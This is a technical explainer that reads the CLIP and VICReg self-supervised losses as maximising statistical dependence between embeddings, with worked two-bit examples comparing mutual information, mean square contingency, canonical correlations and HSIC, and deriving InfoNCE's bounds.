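# What CLIP and VICReg optimise: self-supervised losses read as maximising dependence between representations

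## What do CLIP and VICReg train, and with what losses?

Self-supervised learning trains a neural network on data that nobody has labelled by hand. One common form takes two versions of each example, such as a photograph and its caption, or two differently cropped and recoloured copies of one photograph, and trains a network to turn both into matching vectors. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI, 2021) introduced CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which does this with images and text. *VICReg* (Bardes, Ponce and LeCun, 2021) introduced Variance-Invariance-Covariance Regularization, which does it mainly with altered copies of images. Both methods produce general-purpose vectors useful for classification or search.

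The losses of CLIP and VICReg look quite different (a loss is the number that training drives down). CLIP's loss measures how well the model matches each image to its own caption among thousands. VICReg's loss adds up three penalties and uses no mismatched pairs. Theorists have nevertheless argued that the two do the same kind of thing. Mehta and Harchaoui (2025) say so most directly in *A Generalization Theory for Zero-Shot Prediction*, where they call objectives such as CLIP's and VICReg's "implicit forms of dependence maximization" between the two sets of vectors. They present this as an existing intuition that they want to make explicit. Testing it requires the exact losses and care about which dependence is meant.

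### Pairs, encoders and collapse

Matched pairs (X, Z) come from a joint distribution, which we call the pair distribution. For CLIP, Radford and colleagues collected 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. For VICReg, Bardes and colleagues made each pair from a single image by cropping it twice at random, each time to between 8% and 100% of its area, and then randomly flipping, recolouring or blurring each crop.

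An encoder alpha turns X into a vector of d numbers, the embedding A = alpha(X), and a second encoder beta turns Z into B = beta(Z). In CLIP, alpha is an image network and beta is a text network. In VICReg, the two encoders usually share all their weights, though they need not.

As a toy example, let X be two independent fair coin flips, x1 and x2, each scored +1 or -1. Let Z be a noisy copy of X in which z1 equals x1 with probability 0.95 and z2 equals x2 with probability 0.75. A sensible pair of encoders would copy the bits, giving A = (x1, x2) and B = (z1, z2).

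Suppose the loss measures only agreement, as the average squared distance between A and B. A mismatched bit contributes 4, so copying gives a loss of 4 × 0.05 + 4 × 0.25 = 1.2. Encoders that ignore their input and always output the same vector give a loss of 0, which is lower than any useful encoders achieve. This is full collapse. In a milder form, both coordinates carry the first bit, so that A = (x1, x1) and B = (z1, z1). The loss is then 0.4, still lower than for copying, but the second bit is lost and half the embedding is redundant. Researchers call this dimensional collapse, and *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (Balestriero, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2023) reports that a significant share of paired-embedding methods suffer from it.

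Collapse also shows that agreement differs from dependence, because two embeddings that equal the same constant agree perfectly but are statistically independent. Conversely, if B = -A, the embeddings disagree but each determines the other. A loss that rewards agreement therefore needs something else to be read as rewarding dependence, and CLIP and VICReg differ in what they add.

### CLIP's loss

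Radford and colleagues first trained a model to predict the words of each caption. It learned to recognise the classes of ImageNet (a standard image-classification benchmark) three times more slowly than a simple baseline that predicted the words without their order. Training that baseline instead to predict only which caption goes with which image made it a further four times more efficient.

The resulting task works on a batch of N pairs. Each encoder ends in a linear projection, and the code rescales every projected vector to length 1. Write a_i for the i-th image vector and b_j for the j-th text vector. Their inner product is then the cosine similarity, which lies between -1 and 1. The code multiplies it by a learned positive number k, the logit scale, and computes

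    L_image = -(1/N) Σ_i log( exp(k a_i·b_i) / Σ_j exp(k a_i·b_j) )
    L_text  = -(1/N) Σ_i log( exp(k a_i·b_i) / Σ_j exp(k a_j·b_i) )
    L_CLIP  = (L_image + L_text) / 2

The fraction in L_image is the probability that the model assigns to the true caption of image i, out of all N captions in the batch. The fraction in L_text is the probability it assigns to the true image of a caption, out of all N images. Each half is a cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, with the N captions or N images as the classes. This kind of loss is called InfoNCE, and Radford and colleagues trace it to a 2016 method for learning similarity measures.

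The mismatched pairs in the denominators counter full collapse. If all embeddings coincide, every fraction equals 1/N and the loss is log N. Radford and colleagues used a batch of 32,768, for which log N is about 10.4. Encoders that learn anything usable about which images and texts match can get below that. Each batch contains roughly a billion image-text combinations, of which 32,768 are matched pairs.

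The loss could hardly work without the logit scale, k. With k fixed at 1 and a batch of this size, the model could never give a true caption more than about 0.02% probability, even if every wrong caption's embedding pointed in exactly the opposite direction to the image's. Radford and colleagues started k at about 14 (a temperature, 1/k, of 0.07) and let training adjust it. They capped it at 100, which they found necessary to keep training stable. CLIP's scores therefore always lie between -100 and 100, a restriction that many idealised accounts of the loss leave out.

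### VICReg's loss

VICReg has no mismatched pairs and does not rescale its vectors. For a batch of n pairs, let a_i be the embedding of the i-th item in one branch, ā the batch average, and a^j the list of values that coordinate j takes across the batch. Bardes and colleagues write Z and Z' for the two batches of embeddings; with A and B in their place, their six equations are

    (1)  v(A) = (1/d) Σ_j max(0, γ - S(a^j, ε))
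    (2)  S(x, ε) = sqrt( Var(x) + ε )
    (3)  C(A) = (1/(n-1)) Σ_i (a_i - ā)(a_i - ā)^T
    (4)  c(A) = (1/d) Σ_{i≠j} ( C(A)_ij )²
    (5)  s(A, B) = (1/n) Σ_i ‖a_i - b_i‖²
    (6)  loss = λ s(A, B) + μ ( v(A) + v(B) ) + ν ( c(A) + c(B) )

The invariance term s is the agreement term from the toy case. The variance term v penalises a coordinate only while its standard deviation over the batch is below the target γ. The covariance term c adds up the squared off-diagonal entries of C(A), the within-branch covariance matrix S_AA, so it penalises coordinates of one embedding that vary together. The published settings are λ = μ = 25, ν = 1, γ = 1 and ε = 0.0001, with a batch of 2,048.

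The variance and covariance terms act on each branch separately, and only the squared distance in equation 5 combines A with B. Bardes and colleagues chose this design because two branches that process different kinds of data may need different amounts of regularisation. They tested this on photographs and captions from the MS-COCO dataset. VICReg ranked the right caption first for 33.6% of images, against 31.4% for Barlow Twins, a related method that penalises correlations across the branches, and 30.3% for a contrastive loss. When Mehta and Harchaoui restate VICReg, they use a different loss, whose covariance term penalises the cross-covariance S_AB instead.

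Bardes and colleagues also trained with some of the terms removed, for 100 epochs (passes through the data) on ImageNet, and then fitted a linear classifier to the frozen network. Training collapsed with the agreement term alone and with agreement plus covariance. Agreement plus variance reached 57.5% accuracy, and all three terms at the published weights reached 68.6%. Setting all three weights to 1 also caused collapse, whereas weights of 5, 5 and 1 gave 68.1%, so preventing collapse depends on the weights as well as the terms.

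The toy case shows why. With the published weights, three choices of encoder cost the following:

| Encoders | Invariance | Variance | Covariance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant outputs | 0 | 49.5 | 0 | 49.5 |
| Copy both bits | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| First bit twice | 10 | 0 | 2 | 12 |

Copying now has a lower loss than constant outputs, as intended. *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026), a robotics paper that borrows VICReg's variance and covariance terms, shows more generally that these penalties rule out a constant encoder as the best solution only if some other encoder achieves a lower total loss. But the redundant embedding has an even lower loss, because the weight of 1 on covariance is small next to the weight of 25 on agreement. The penalty for duplication grows with the size of the embedding (d identical coordinates of unit variance add d - 1 to the loss in each branch), so two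 coordinates are an extreme case. The example still shows that the covariance term penalises redundancy without ruling it out.

How strongly VICReg penalises disagreement between the two embeddings depends on whether one follows the paper's equations or its code. Equation 5 sums the squared differences over the coordinates, while the pseudocode calls a standard function that averages them. For an embedding of 8,192 numbers, the agreement term is 8,192 times smaller in the code than in the equation, relative to the other two terms, so the 25 to 25 to 1 weighting has a different effect in each version.

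Bardes and colleagues called it crucial that equation 1 uses the standard deviation and not the variance, because the gradient of the variance fades as embeddings shrink. Dizayee (2026), in *The Standard Deviation in VICReg Buys a Safety Margin*, tested this by training small networks with both versions on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny labelled images. The two tied at about 89.5% accuracy at the default variance weight of the library he built on, which scales the terms differently from the VICReg paper. When he lowered the weight, the variance version collapsed between 0.4 and 0.35, while the standard-deviation version did not collapse until the weight was between 0.01 and 0.003. Calling the choice crucial was too strong for this setup, though the gradient argument held up.

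### The layers that VICReg throws away

VICReg applies its loss to the output of an extra network that is discarded after training. The main network, a ResNet-50, outputs 2,048 numbers, which are kept for later use. The extra network has three layers, each 8,192 units wide, and turns these numbers into the embedding used in equations 1 to 6. Bardes and colleagues call it the expander, while in most other methods it is called the projector. They intend it to eliminate the information by which the two views differ, and to expand the vector nonlinearly so that decorrelating the embedding reduces dependence, not just correlation, among the 2,048 numbers.

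Balestriero and colleagues report that adding a projector raises VICReg's ImageNet accuracy after 100 epochs from around 48% to around 68%. They report a similar gain for SimCLR, the image-only counterpart of CLIP that matches altered copies of the same image within a batch.

CLIP has only the linear projection, and its users keep it. To classify a photograph without further training, they embed the names of the candidate classes with the text encoder and choose the class whose embedding is closest to the image's. A result about dependence between A and B therefore describes the vectors that CLIP's users work with. VICReg's users don't use A and B after training, so applying the result to the layer they keep requires a further argument.

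### Where the two families stand

Both lines of work have moved on from the original losses. On the image-text side, *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) combined matching with caption generation and with self-supervised losses on the images alone, and the combination beat its predecessor SigLIP at every model size. Its matching loss is a sigmoid loss, which classifies each image-text pair independently as matched or not, so captions no longer compete for an image within the batch as they do in CLIP (*Person Re-ID in 2025*, 2026).

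*LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) replaced VICReg's variance and covariance penalties with a single one, SIGReg, which pushes the whole distribution of embeddings towards a Gaussian with equal spread in every direction. A large vision model trained this way reached 79% on ImageNet with a linear classifier. In *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, Das and Chaudhari (2026) found that the trained features don't match this Gaussian target and argued that the agreement term conflicts with it. Their looser penalty matched LeJEPA's ImageNet accuracy in 4.7 times fewer epochs. VICReg's own terms remain in use, sometimes alongside the newer penalty. For example, *Vision-Language Agents Can Learn in Their Own Latent Worlds* (2026) combines a SIGReg-style penalty with a VICReg-style floor on the standard deviation.

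### Three things "dependence" can mean

The claim that these losses maximise dependence is easy to misread, because a paired-embedding method involves dependence in three places.

The raw inputs X and Z are dependent. In the toy case, x1 and z1 have correlation 0.9, and x2 and z2 have correlation 0.5. These correlations are properties of the data, so training doesn't change them. Changing them requires different data, such as more harshly cropped images or captions that describe the pictures better.

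Training shapes the dependence between the two embeddings A and B. Each encoder sees only its own input, so encoding can lose dependence that the inputs had but cannot create any. Constant encoders lose all of it. Encoders that output the first bit twice keep only the strong link, while encoders that copy their inputs keep both the strong and the weak link. Mehta and Harchaoui's phrase refers to this dependence.

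Dependence can also exist among the coordinates of a single embedding. It is total in (x1, x1) and absent in (x1, x2). VICReg's covariance term reduces this dependence only by reducing correlation, and uncorrelated coordinates can still be dependent. For example, if a coordinate u is distributed symmetrically around zero, it is uncorrelated with a second coordinate equal to u², even though u determines u² completely. VICReg could therefore raise dependence between its branches while lowering it within each one.

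Mehta and Harchaoui's theory centres on the mean square contingency, which measures the dependence between X and Z. That dependence is fixed before training starts, so saying that a loss maximises dependence requires a measure that also applies to the representations A and B, and a reason to think that the loss tracks it.

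## How is dependence between two sets of representations measured?

Work on CLIP and VICReg repeatedly uses four measures of dependence: mutual information, mean square contingency, canonical correlations and the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC). All four apply to any two random variables, including the raw inputs X and Z and the embeddings A and B. The definitions below use X and Z, and replacing these with A and B gives the quantities that training can change.

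### The density ratio

Every measure except HSIC starts from the density ratio,

    r(x, z) = p(x, z) / ( p(x) p(z) )

The numerator is the probability (or density) of x and z occurring together as a true pair, and the denominator is the probability of their occurring together if the pairs were shuffled at random. A photograph of a dog and the caption "a dog on a beach" have a ratio r far above 1, while the same photograph and a caption about tax forms have a ratio near 0. X and Z are independent exactly when r equals 1 everywhere.

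The ratio also converts one kind of average into another. Write E_pair for an average over true pairs and E_ind for an average over independent pairs, where x and z come from different random examples. For any function h of x and z,

    E_pair[ h ] = E_ind[ r h ]

because multiplying by r turns p(x) p(z) into p(x, z). Most of the arguments below use this identity.

In the two-bit example from the previous section, z1 matches x1 with probability 0.95 and z2 matches x2 with probability 0.75. The two errors are independent of each other and of X. The ratio then depends only on which bits match:

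| Bits that match | Share of true pairs | Share of independent pairs | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 71.25% | 25% | 2.85 |
| First only | 23.75% | 25% | 0.95 |
| Second only | 3.75% | 25% | 0.15 |
| Neither | 1.25% | 25% | 0.05 |

The bits are independent of each other, so r is also a product of one factor per bit, (1 + 0.9 x1 z1)(1 + 0.5 x2 z2).

### Mutual information and mean square contingency

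The logarithm of r is the pointwise mutual information of x and z. Its average over true pairs is the mutual information, I. The mean square contingency, C, is the average squared distance of r from 1 over independent pairs:

    I = E_pair[ log r ]
    C = E_ind[ (r - 1)² ]

In the two-bit example, I is the average of the logarithms of the four ratios, weighted by the shares of true pairs. It equals 0.902 bits, or 0.625 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The first bit contributes 0.714 bits and the second 0.189. C is the average of the four values of (r - 1)², which are 3.4225, 0.0025, 0.7225 and 0.9025, so C = 1.2625.

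Both measures are zero when X and Z are independent and positive otherwise, but they can differ a great deal. *Kernel Measures of Conditional Dependence* (Fukumizu, Gretton and colleagues) notes that I in nats never exceeds C. This follows from averaging the inequality log r ≤ r - 1 over true pairs, which gives I on the left and E_ind[r²] - 1 = C on the right. The gap grows when matches are rare and specific. If there are N equally likely images, each with a unique caption, r is N for every true pair and 0 otherwise, so I = log N while C = N - 1. With N = 32,768, the size of a CLIP batch, I is 10.4 nats and C is 32,767.

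Rényi (1959), in *On Measures of Dependence*, set out seven properties that a measure of dependence should have. One is that it should be zero only when the variables are independent. Ordinary correlation lacks this property, since it was zero for the dependent pair u and u². Another is that the measure should not change when a one-to-one function relabels either variable. Mutual information, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, has all seven properties. The mean square contingency (Rényi used its square root) has the two properties described above, but no upper limit.

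Invariance to relabelling is useful in statistics when variables come in arbitrary units, but it is awkward for training encoders, because an encoder itself relabels its input.

### Canonical correlations and the expansion of r

Correlation depends on how X and Z are coded. One way to avoid this is to search over all functions f of X and g of Z with mean 0 and variance 1 for the pair with the highest correlation. Rényi calls this highest correlation, σ_1, the maximal correlation, and the functions that reach it are f_1 and g_1. Next, σ_2 is the highest correlation between functions f_2 and g_2 that are uncorrelated with f_1 and g_1 respectively, and so on. The numbers σ_k are the canonical correlations, and the functions f_k and g_k are the singular functions.

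Michaeli, Wang and Livescu (2015), in *Nonparametric Canonical Correlation Analysis*, explain where the second name comes from. Consider the operation that takes a function g of Z and returns its expected value given X = x. This is a linear operation, like multiplication by a matrix, and it has a singular value decomposition. Its singular values are the canonical correlations, and each singular function satisfies

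    E[ g_k(Z) | X = x ] = σ_k f_k(x)

So σ_k also measures how well one side predicts a function of the other. Constant functions satisfy the equation too, with a singular value of 1. Michaeli and colleagues count the constant pair as the first and discard it because it carries no information. Here the numbering starts with the next pair.

In the two-bit example, the expected value of z1 given x is 0.9 x1, and that of z2 is 0.5 x2. The product z1 z2 equals x1 x2 when both bits match or neither does, which happens in 72.5% of true pairs, so its expected value given x is 0.45 x1 x2. The canonical correlations are therefore 0.9, 0.5 and 0.45, and there are no others because any function of two bits is a linear combination of 1, x1, x2 and x1 x2.

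These functions and correlations are enough to rebuild the density ratio:

    r(x, z) = 1 + Σ_k σ_k f_k(x) g_k(z)

Multiplying out the two factors of r in the example gives this form, 1 + 0.9 x1 z1 + 0.5 x2 z2 + 0.45 x1 x2 z1 z2. If X and Z take finitely many values, the expansion comes from the singular value decomposition of a matrix with a row for each x and a column for each z. Each entry is (r - 1) multiplied by the square root of p(x) p(z), and the singular values are the σ_k. *Another generalization of the bivariate FGM distribution with two-dimensional extensions* (Cuadras and Díaz, 2012) credits the general version, which also covers continuous variables, to a 1958 paper by the statistician H. O. Lancaster.

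The expansion also shows why the mean square contingency is the sum of the squared canonical correlations:

1. Subtract 1 from r and square the result. This gives a double sum of terms σ_k σ_l f_k(x) f_l(x) g_k(z) g_l(z).
2. Average over independent pairs. Because x and z are now independent, the average of each term splits into σ_k σ_l E[f_k f_l] E[g_k g_l].
3. The functions on each side have variance 1 and are uncorrelated with one another, so both averages equal 1 when k = l and 0 otherwise. Only the terms σ_k² survive.

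Hence C = Σ_k σ_k². In the example, 0.81 + 0.25 + 0.2025 = 1.2625, the same number that the table of ratios gave.

The expansion requires C to be finite. It fails in Rényi's example of a continuous variable paired with itself, where true pairs all lie on a line that independent pairs hit with probability zero, so r does not exist. The link to independence holds even when C is infinite. Lancaster proved in *On statistical independence and zero correlation in several dimensions* that two variables are independent if and only if every function of one is uncorrelated with every function of the other.

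The expansion is useful for encoders because its right-hand side is almost an inner product. Mehta and Harchaoui keep the first d terms and treat the singular functions as the coordinates of two ideal encoders. The inner product of the two encoders' outputs, weighted by the σ_k, then approximates r, and the error vanishes as d grows. The number of terms needed for a good approximation depends on the data. Cuadras and Díaz measure the quality of the approximation by the share of C that the first d terms account for. They name three families of distributions with infinitely many canonical correlations in which two terms account for about 99% of C. In the two-bit example, two terms account for only 84%, and the shortened sum 1 + 0.9 x1 z1 + 0.5 x2 z2 equals -0.4 when neither bit matches, even though a density ratio cannot be negative.

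### HSIC

The first three measures require the density ratio or a search over all functions, and neither is easy to get from samples of images. HSIC avoids both. Gretton, Bousquet and colleagues (2005), in *Measuring Statistical Dependence with Hilbert-Schmidt Norms*, introduced it. One chooses a feature map φ for one variable and ψ for the other, computes the covariance between every feature of one and every feature of the other, and adds up the squares:

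    HSIC = ‖ E[ φ(A) ψ(B)^T ] - E[ φ(A) ] E[ ψ(B) ]^T ‖²

In practice, HSIC is computed without writing the features down, because the formula depends only on their inner products, which a kernel function computes. With the simplest choice, the linear kernel, the features are the coordinates themselves, and HSIC is the sum of the squared entries of the cross-covariance matrix S_AB. For encoders that copy both bits, S_AB has 0.9 and 0.5 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so HSIC is 0.81 + 0.25 = 1.06. This is less than 1.2625 because a linear kernel misses the product term. Adding x1 x2 and z1 z2 as third coordinates restores it.

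The kernel therefore determines which dependence HSIC can detect. With a Gaussian kernel, and many others, HSIC is zero only under independence, but its size still depends on the kernel. Fukumizu and colleagues removed the kernel's effect by dividing out the covariance of the features within each variable, much as dividing a covariance by the standard deviations gives a correlation. The squared size of the resulting operator equals the mean square contingency for any sufficiently rich kernels, provided that C is finite. The argument is similar to the one above. After normalising, the features on each side are uncorrelated with variance 1, and a rich kernel supplies enough of them to represent any function, so their squared correlations add up to the average of (r - 1)².

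With finite samples the kernel still matters. Fukumizu and colleagues took two independent variables, one with a gap in the middle of its range, and rotated the pair by a small angle, which leaves them uncorrelated but makes them dependent. They tested for independence on 100 samples of 200 points each. At 4.5 degrees, tests with the normalised measure missed the dependence in 11 to 23 samples, depending on the settings. Tests with plain HSIC missed it in 44 or 92, depending on how the kernel width was set, and tests with mutual information, estimated from distances between neighbouring points, missed it in 43 to 62. These tests involved only two variables, and dependence is much harder to test for in an embedding with several thousand coordinates.

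### Encoding cannot raise mutual information

The proof that encoding can lose dependence but never create it takes four steps.

1. Encoders can merge inputs. Every pair (x, z) with alpha(x) = a and beta(z) = b ends up as the single pair (a, b).
2. The density ratio of (a, b) is the average of r(x, z) over the merged pairs, weighted by how often each one occurs among independent pairs. This holds because the probabilities of the merged pairs simply add up, both for true pairs and for independent ones.
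3. By the conversion rule, mutual information equals E_ind[ r log r ]. The function t log t is convex (it curves upwards), so its value at an average is never more than the average of its values. Replacing the ratios in a merged group by their average therefore lowers the group's contribution or leaves it unchanged.
4. Averaging over all the groups gives I(A; B) ≤ I(X; Z).

This is the data-processing inequality. The function (t - 1)² is also convex, so the same steps prove that encoding cannot raise the mean square contingency.

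If both encoders keep only the first bit, the ratios 2.85 and 0.95 average to 1.9, and 0.15 and 0.05 average to 0.1. Mutual information falls from 0.902 to 0.714 bits, and the mean square contingency falls from 1.2625 to 0.81.

Merging loses no dependence when all the pairs in each merged group have the same ratio. An encoder can therefore drop anything unrelated to the other variable, such as a third bit of X that has nothing to do with Z. *Dependence Induced Representations* (Xu and Zheng, 2024) shows that, for variables with finitely many values, the singular functions with non-zero σ_k are the most economical lossless code, meaning that they keep all the dependence and can be computed from any other code that does.

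### Why an untrained encoder already reaches the maximum

An encoder that gives every input a different output loses no information. Every invertible encoder therefore reaches the highest possible mutual information, I(X; Z), whatever else it does to the data. Even an untrained linear layer with a square matrix of random weights is optimal by this standard, because such a matrix is invertible with probability 1.

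Limiting the size of the embedding does not help much. The single number 2 x1 + x2 takes a different value for each of the four inputs, so it retains the full 0.902 bits. Similarly, an image network only has to give different outputs for the different images in the data, and does not have to be invertible for every possible array of pixels.

Codes that maximise mutual information can differ greatly in usefulness. *Self-Supervised Learning with Kernel Dependence Maximization* (Li, Sutherland and colleagues, 2021), which trains image encoders with a loss based on HSIC, gives an example with two source images and a one-dimensional embedding. One encoder sends every altered copy of the first image to 0 and every copy of the second to 1. Another scatters copies of the first image at random over the even numbers up to some limit, and copies of the second over the odd numbers. The mutual information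 between two copies is log 2 in both cases, since either embedding identifies the source image, but a single threshold separates the images only in the first case. Li and colleagues add that the InfoNCE loss strongly favours the separable code, so minimising that loss is not the same as maximising mutual information.

Xu and Zheng (2023), in *Neural Feature Learning in Function Space*, trace the problem to mutual information's origin in communication theory. Relabelling the messages does not change the amount of data to transmit, but recoding the inputs to a simple classifier can greatly change its performance.

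Finite training data makes this problem worse. Suppose that no image or caption repeats among CLIP's 400 million training pairs. Then each image determines its caption within that set, all the canonical correlations are 1, and any encoders that give each item its own vector reach the maximum mutual information of log(400 million), about 19.8 nats. Even random encoders would do this, without capturing anything about what the pictures show. Michaeli and colleagues make the general point that with finite samples one has to impose some smoothness. Kernel methods do so by restricting the functions, and deep versions of canonical correlation analysis by fixing the network's architecture.

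Maximising mutual information therefore cannot by itself explain what CLIP or VICReg learns, since a trained encoder and a random one can both do it. The constraints must determine what the encoders learn. These are the form of the score, the limits on the size and spread of the embeddings, and the functions that the networks can easily represent.

### What each measure ignores

A measure of dependence is invariant to a transformation if applying that transformation to the embeddings leaves the measure's value unchanged. Mutual information, the mean square contingency and the canonical correlations over all functions are invariant to any invertible map applied to either branch separately. Canonical correlations restricted to linear functions of the coordinates are invariant to invertible linear maps, such as rotating the embedding or rescaling a coordinate, but not to nonlinear ones. HSIC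 with a linear kernel is invariant only to rotations and shifts of each branch, so rescaling changes it.

The table compares five pairs of encoders for the two-bit example. The size-corrected column is HSIC divided by the square root of HSIC(A, A) × HSIC(B, B), a correction that Li and colleagues attribute to earlier work. The last column is the sum of the squared linear canonical correlations, which equals linear HSIC computed after making the coordinates of each branch uncorrelated with variance 1.

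| Encoders | Mutual information (bits) | Mean square contingency | Linear HSIC | Size-corrected HSIC | Squared linear canonical correlations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy both bits | 0.902 | 1.2625 | 1.06 | 0.53 | 1.06 |
| Copy both bits, all values doubled | 0.902 | 1.2625 | 16.96 | 0.53 | 1.06 |
| First bit twice | 0.714 | 0.81 | 3.24 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Both bits in one number, 2 x1 + x2 and 2 z1 + z2 | 0.902 | 1.2625 | 16.81 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
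| Mismatched codes, (x1, x1 x2) and (z2, z1 z2) | 0.902 | 1.2625 | 0.2025 | 0.10 | 0.2025 |

Linear HSIC can increase without the embeddings gaining any information. Doubling every value multiplies it by 16, and repeating a coordinate also raises it. If each branch outputs the first bit twice, all four entries of S_AB are 0.9, so HSIC is 4 × 0.81 = 3.24, three times its value for encoders that keep both bits. With d copies it would be 0.81 d². A loss that maximised linear HSIC alone would therefore reward large, redundant embeddings, which is dimensional collapse again. A Gaussian kernel has a maximum value, so scaling up the embeddings cannot raise HSIC without limit, but HSIC still depends on their scale.

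Correcting for size removes the effect of doubling the scale but still favours redundancy, since repeating the first bit scores 0.81 and keeping both bits scores 0.53. Of the three columns that use only linear functions of the coordinates, only the last both ignores scale and ranks keeping two bits above repeating one, because it corrects for covariance within each branch as well as overall size.

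The mismatched codes show the opposite problem. Each encoder is invertible, so mutual information is at its maximum, the same as for plain copies, but an inner product between A and B captures almost none of the dependence.

Michaeli and colleagues maximise the average inner product E[A · B] while requiring each branch to have d uncorrelated coordinates with mean 0 and variance 1. This problem does distinguish these encoders. The maximum is σ_1 + ... + σ_d, and the first d singular functions reach it. For two coordinates in the example, the maximum is 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4. Copying both bits achieves this, while the mismatched codes get 0.45 and the repeated bit breaks the constraint. The solution is still not unique, because rotating both embeddings in the same way changes neither the inner product nor the constraint. But if σ_d is strictly larger than σ_{d+1}, every solution contains the same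 d functions up to that shared rotation, so the constraint determines which parts of the dependence the encoders keep.

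## What is CLIP's loss maximising at its optimum?

CLIP's loss depends on the embeddings a and b only through the scores s(x, z) = k a·b, where k is the logit scale. We can first let s be any function of an image and a caption, find the function that minimises the loss, and then ask how closely two encoders can approximate it.

### The best score is the log density ratio

CLIP compares each image x with the N captions in its batch. One caption, at a random position in the list, is the true partner of x. The other N - 1 belong to other images, so they are independent of x. Bayes' rule then gives the best possible guess about which caption is the partner.

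1. If caption j is the partner, the list has probability p(z_j | x) times the product of p(z_i) over all the other captions.
2. Dividing by the product of p(z_i) over all N captions does not affect the comparison between positions. It leaves p(z_j | x) / p(z_j), which is the density ratio r(x, z_j).
3. The probability that caption j is the partner is therefore r(x, z_j) / Σ_i r(x, z_i).
4. A cross-entropy loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true ones. The model's probabilities are exp(s(x, z_j)) / Σ_i exp(s(x, z_i)), so the two agree on every list only if s(x, z) = log r(x, z) + c(x).

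The function c(x) is arbitrary because adding the same number to all of one image's scores leaves its probabilities unchanged. A model trained on L_image alone could therefore rank captions perfectly for each image but fail to find the image that fits a caption, since an image with a large enough c(x) would score highest for every caption.

L_text removes this freedom. On its own it has the minimisers log r(x, z) + d(z), with a free function of the caption. As Gupta, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning*, prove, log r minimises both halves at once, so any minimiser of the sum must minimise each half. Then c(x) = d(z) for essentially all pairs, which is possible only if both are constant:

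    s*(x, z) = log r(x, z) + constant

The best score is the pointwise mutual information plus a constant. This holds for every batch size of 2 or more, provided r is positive everywhere.

### The bound on mutual information

The link between this kind of loss and mutual information goes back to van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*. Their derivation replaces the sum over mismatched examples by its average, which is only an approximation, but there is a short exact argument. Let z_1 be the true partner and put the optimal scores into the loss:

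    log N - L_image = E[ log r(x, z_1) ] - E[ log r̄ ],   where r̄ = (1/N) Σ_j r(x, z_j)

The first average is the mutual information I(X; Z). The second is the average logarithm of r̄, which is the probability of the caption list when one caption is the partner of x, divided by its probability when none is. Because the average is over draws from the distribution in the numerator, it is a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. A KL divergence is never negative, so log N - L_image is at most I(X; Z). Other scores only make the loss larger, so the bound still holds, and the same argument applies to L_text.

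CLIP's scores depend on the inputs only through the embeddings, so the argument also works with A and B in place of X and Z. Together with the data-processing inequality this gives

    log N - L_CLIP ≤ I(A; B) ≤ I(X; Z)

If CLIP's loss is L, the embeddings have at least log N - L of mutual information, so lowering the loss raises this lower bound on their dependence. Embeddings with high mutual information can still have a high loss.

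The loss cannot fall below zero, so the mutual information it guarantees never exceeds log N, which is 15 bits at CLIP's batch size. The mutual information within the training set is about 28.6 bits if no image or caption repeats, so even a loss of zero would guarantee little more than half of it. This kind of limit extends beyond InfoNCE, since McAllester and Stratos proved in 2020 that any lower bound on mutual information that holds with high probability for every distribution is limited by the logarithm of the sample size.

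### What a finite batch measures

The loss falls short of the mutual information even when the cap is far away. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues, 2025) shows that the best scores reach the K-way Jensen-Shannon divergence, where K is the N used here. For a given image, there are N distributions over caption lists, one for each position the partner could occupy. The divergence is the average KL divergence from each of these to their mixture. It equals the information a list of captions carries about which one is the partner.

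In the two-bit example, the mutual information is 0.625 nats, which is below the cap of 0.693 for a batch of two, yet even the best scores reach only 0.286 nats. This is because the wrong caption often fits about as well as the right one.

Ryu and colleagues also give a formula for the most InfoNCE can reach, but it is not a valid upper bound because the proof applies Jensen's inequality in the wrong direction. For a true divergence of 2 bits, the formula gives 1.19 bits with 4 samples and 1.93 bits with 64, and a small counterexample exceeds both. Suppose the mismatched samples are uniform over four symbols and the true sample is always the same one of those four. The density ratio of the true sample is 4, so the divergence is 2 bits. In a list of 4, each of the three mismatched samples equals the true symbol with probability 1/4. If m of them do, the best guess at the true sample's position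 is right with probability 1/(1 + m). The optimum is therefore 2 - E[log2(1 + m)], which is 1.32 bits with 4 samples and about 1.97 bits with 64.

Used in the right direction, the same inequality gives a floor, and it involves the mean square contingency C:

    best value of (log N - L_CLIP) ≥ I(X; Z) - log(1 + C/N)

In the counterexample, the corresponding floors are exactly 1.19 and 1.93 bits. The correction does not change the main conclusion of Ryu and colleagues, that the optimum is strictly below the mutual information at every finite batch size unless the variables are independent.

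The floor also shows that the shortfall from the mutual information is small when the batch is much larger than C. The two-bit example has C = 1.2625, so at a batch of 32,768 the shortfall is below 0.0001 nats. If each of M images has a unique caption, C is M - 1, and the shortfall is small only when the batch is much larger than M. When the batch size N is much smaller than M, the floor is just below the cap of log N, so the best scores almost reach the cap but remain far below the mutual information of log M. The mean square contingency C therefore affects CLIP's loss, although the loss does not maximise it.

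### Why InfoNCE is not a consistent estimator

A consistent estimator approaches the true value as the data grow. The average of log N - L over more and more batches of the same size instead approaches the K-way Jensen-Shannon divergence, so removing the error requires larger batches, not just more data.

One might hope to skip the loss and average the trained scores over true pairs, since the mutual information is the average of log r. With L_image alone this gives I(X; Z) plus the average of the unknown c(x). With both directions it still leaves an unknown constant. Ryu and colleagues fix this by adding an extra class to the classification task, which they call an anchor: the possibility that none of the candidates is the partner. If the anchor has weight ν, the correct probability for candidate j is

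    r(x, z_j) / ( ν + Σ_i r(x, z_i) )

Multiplying all the ratios by a constant now changes the answer, so the best scores must recover r itself.

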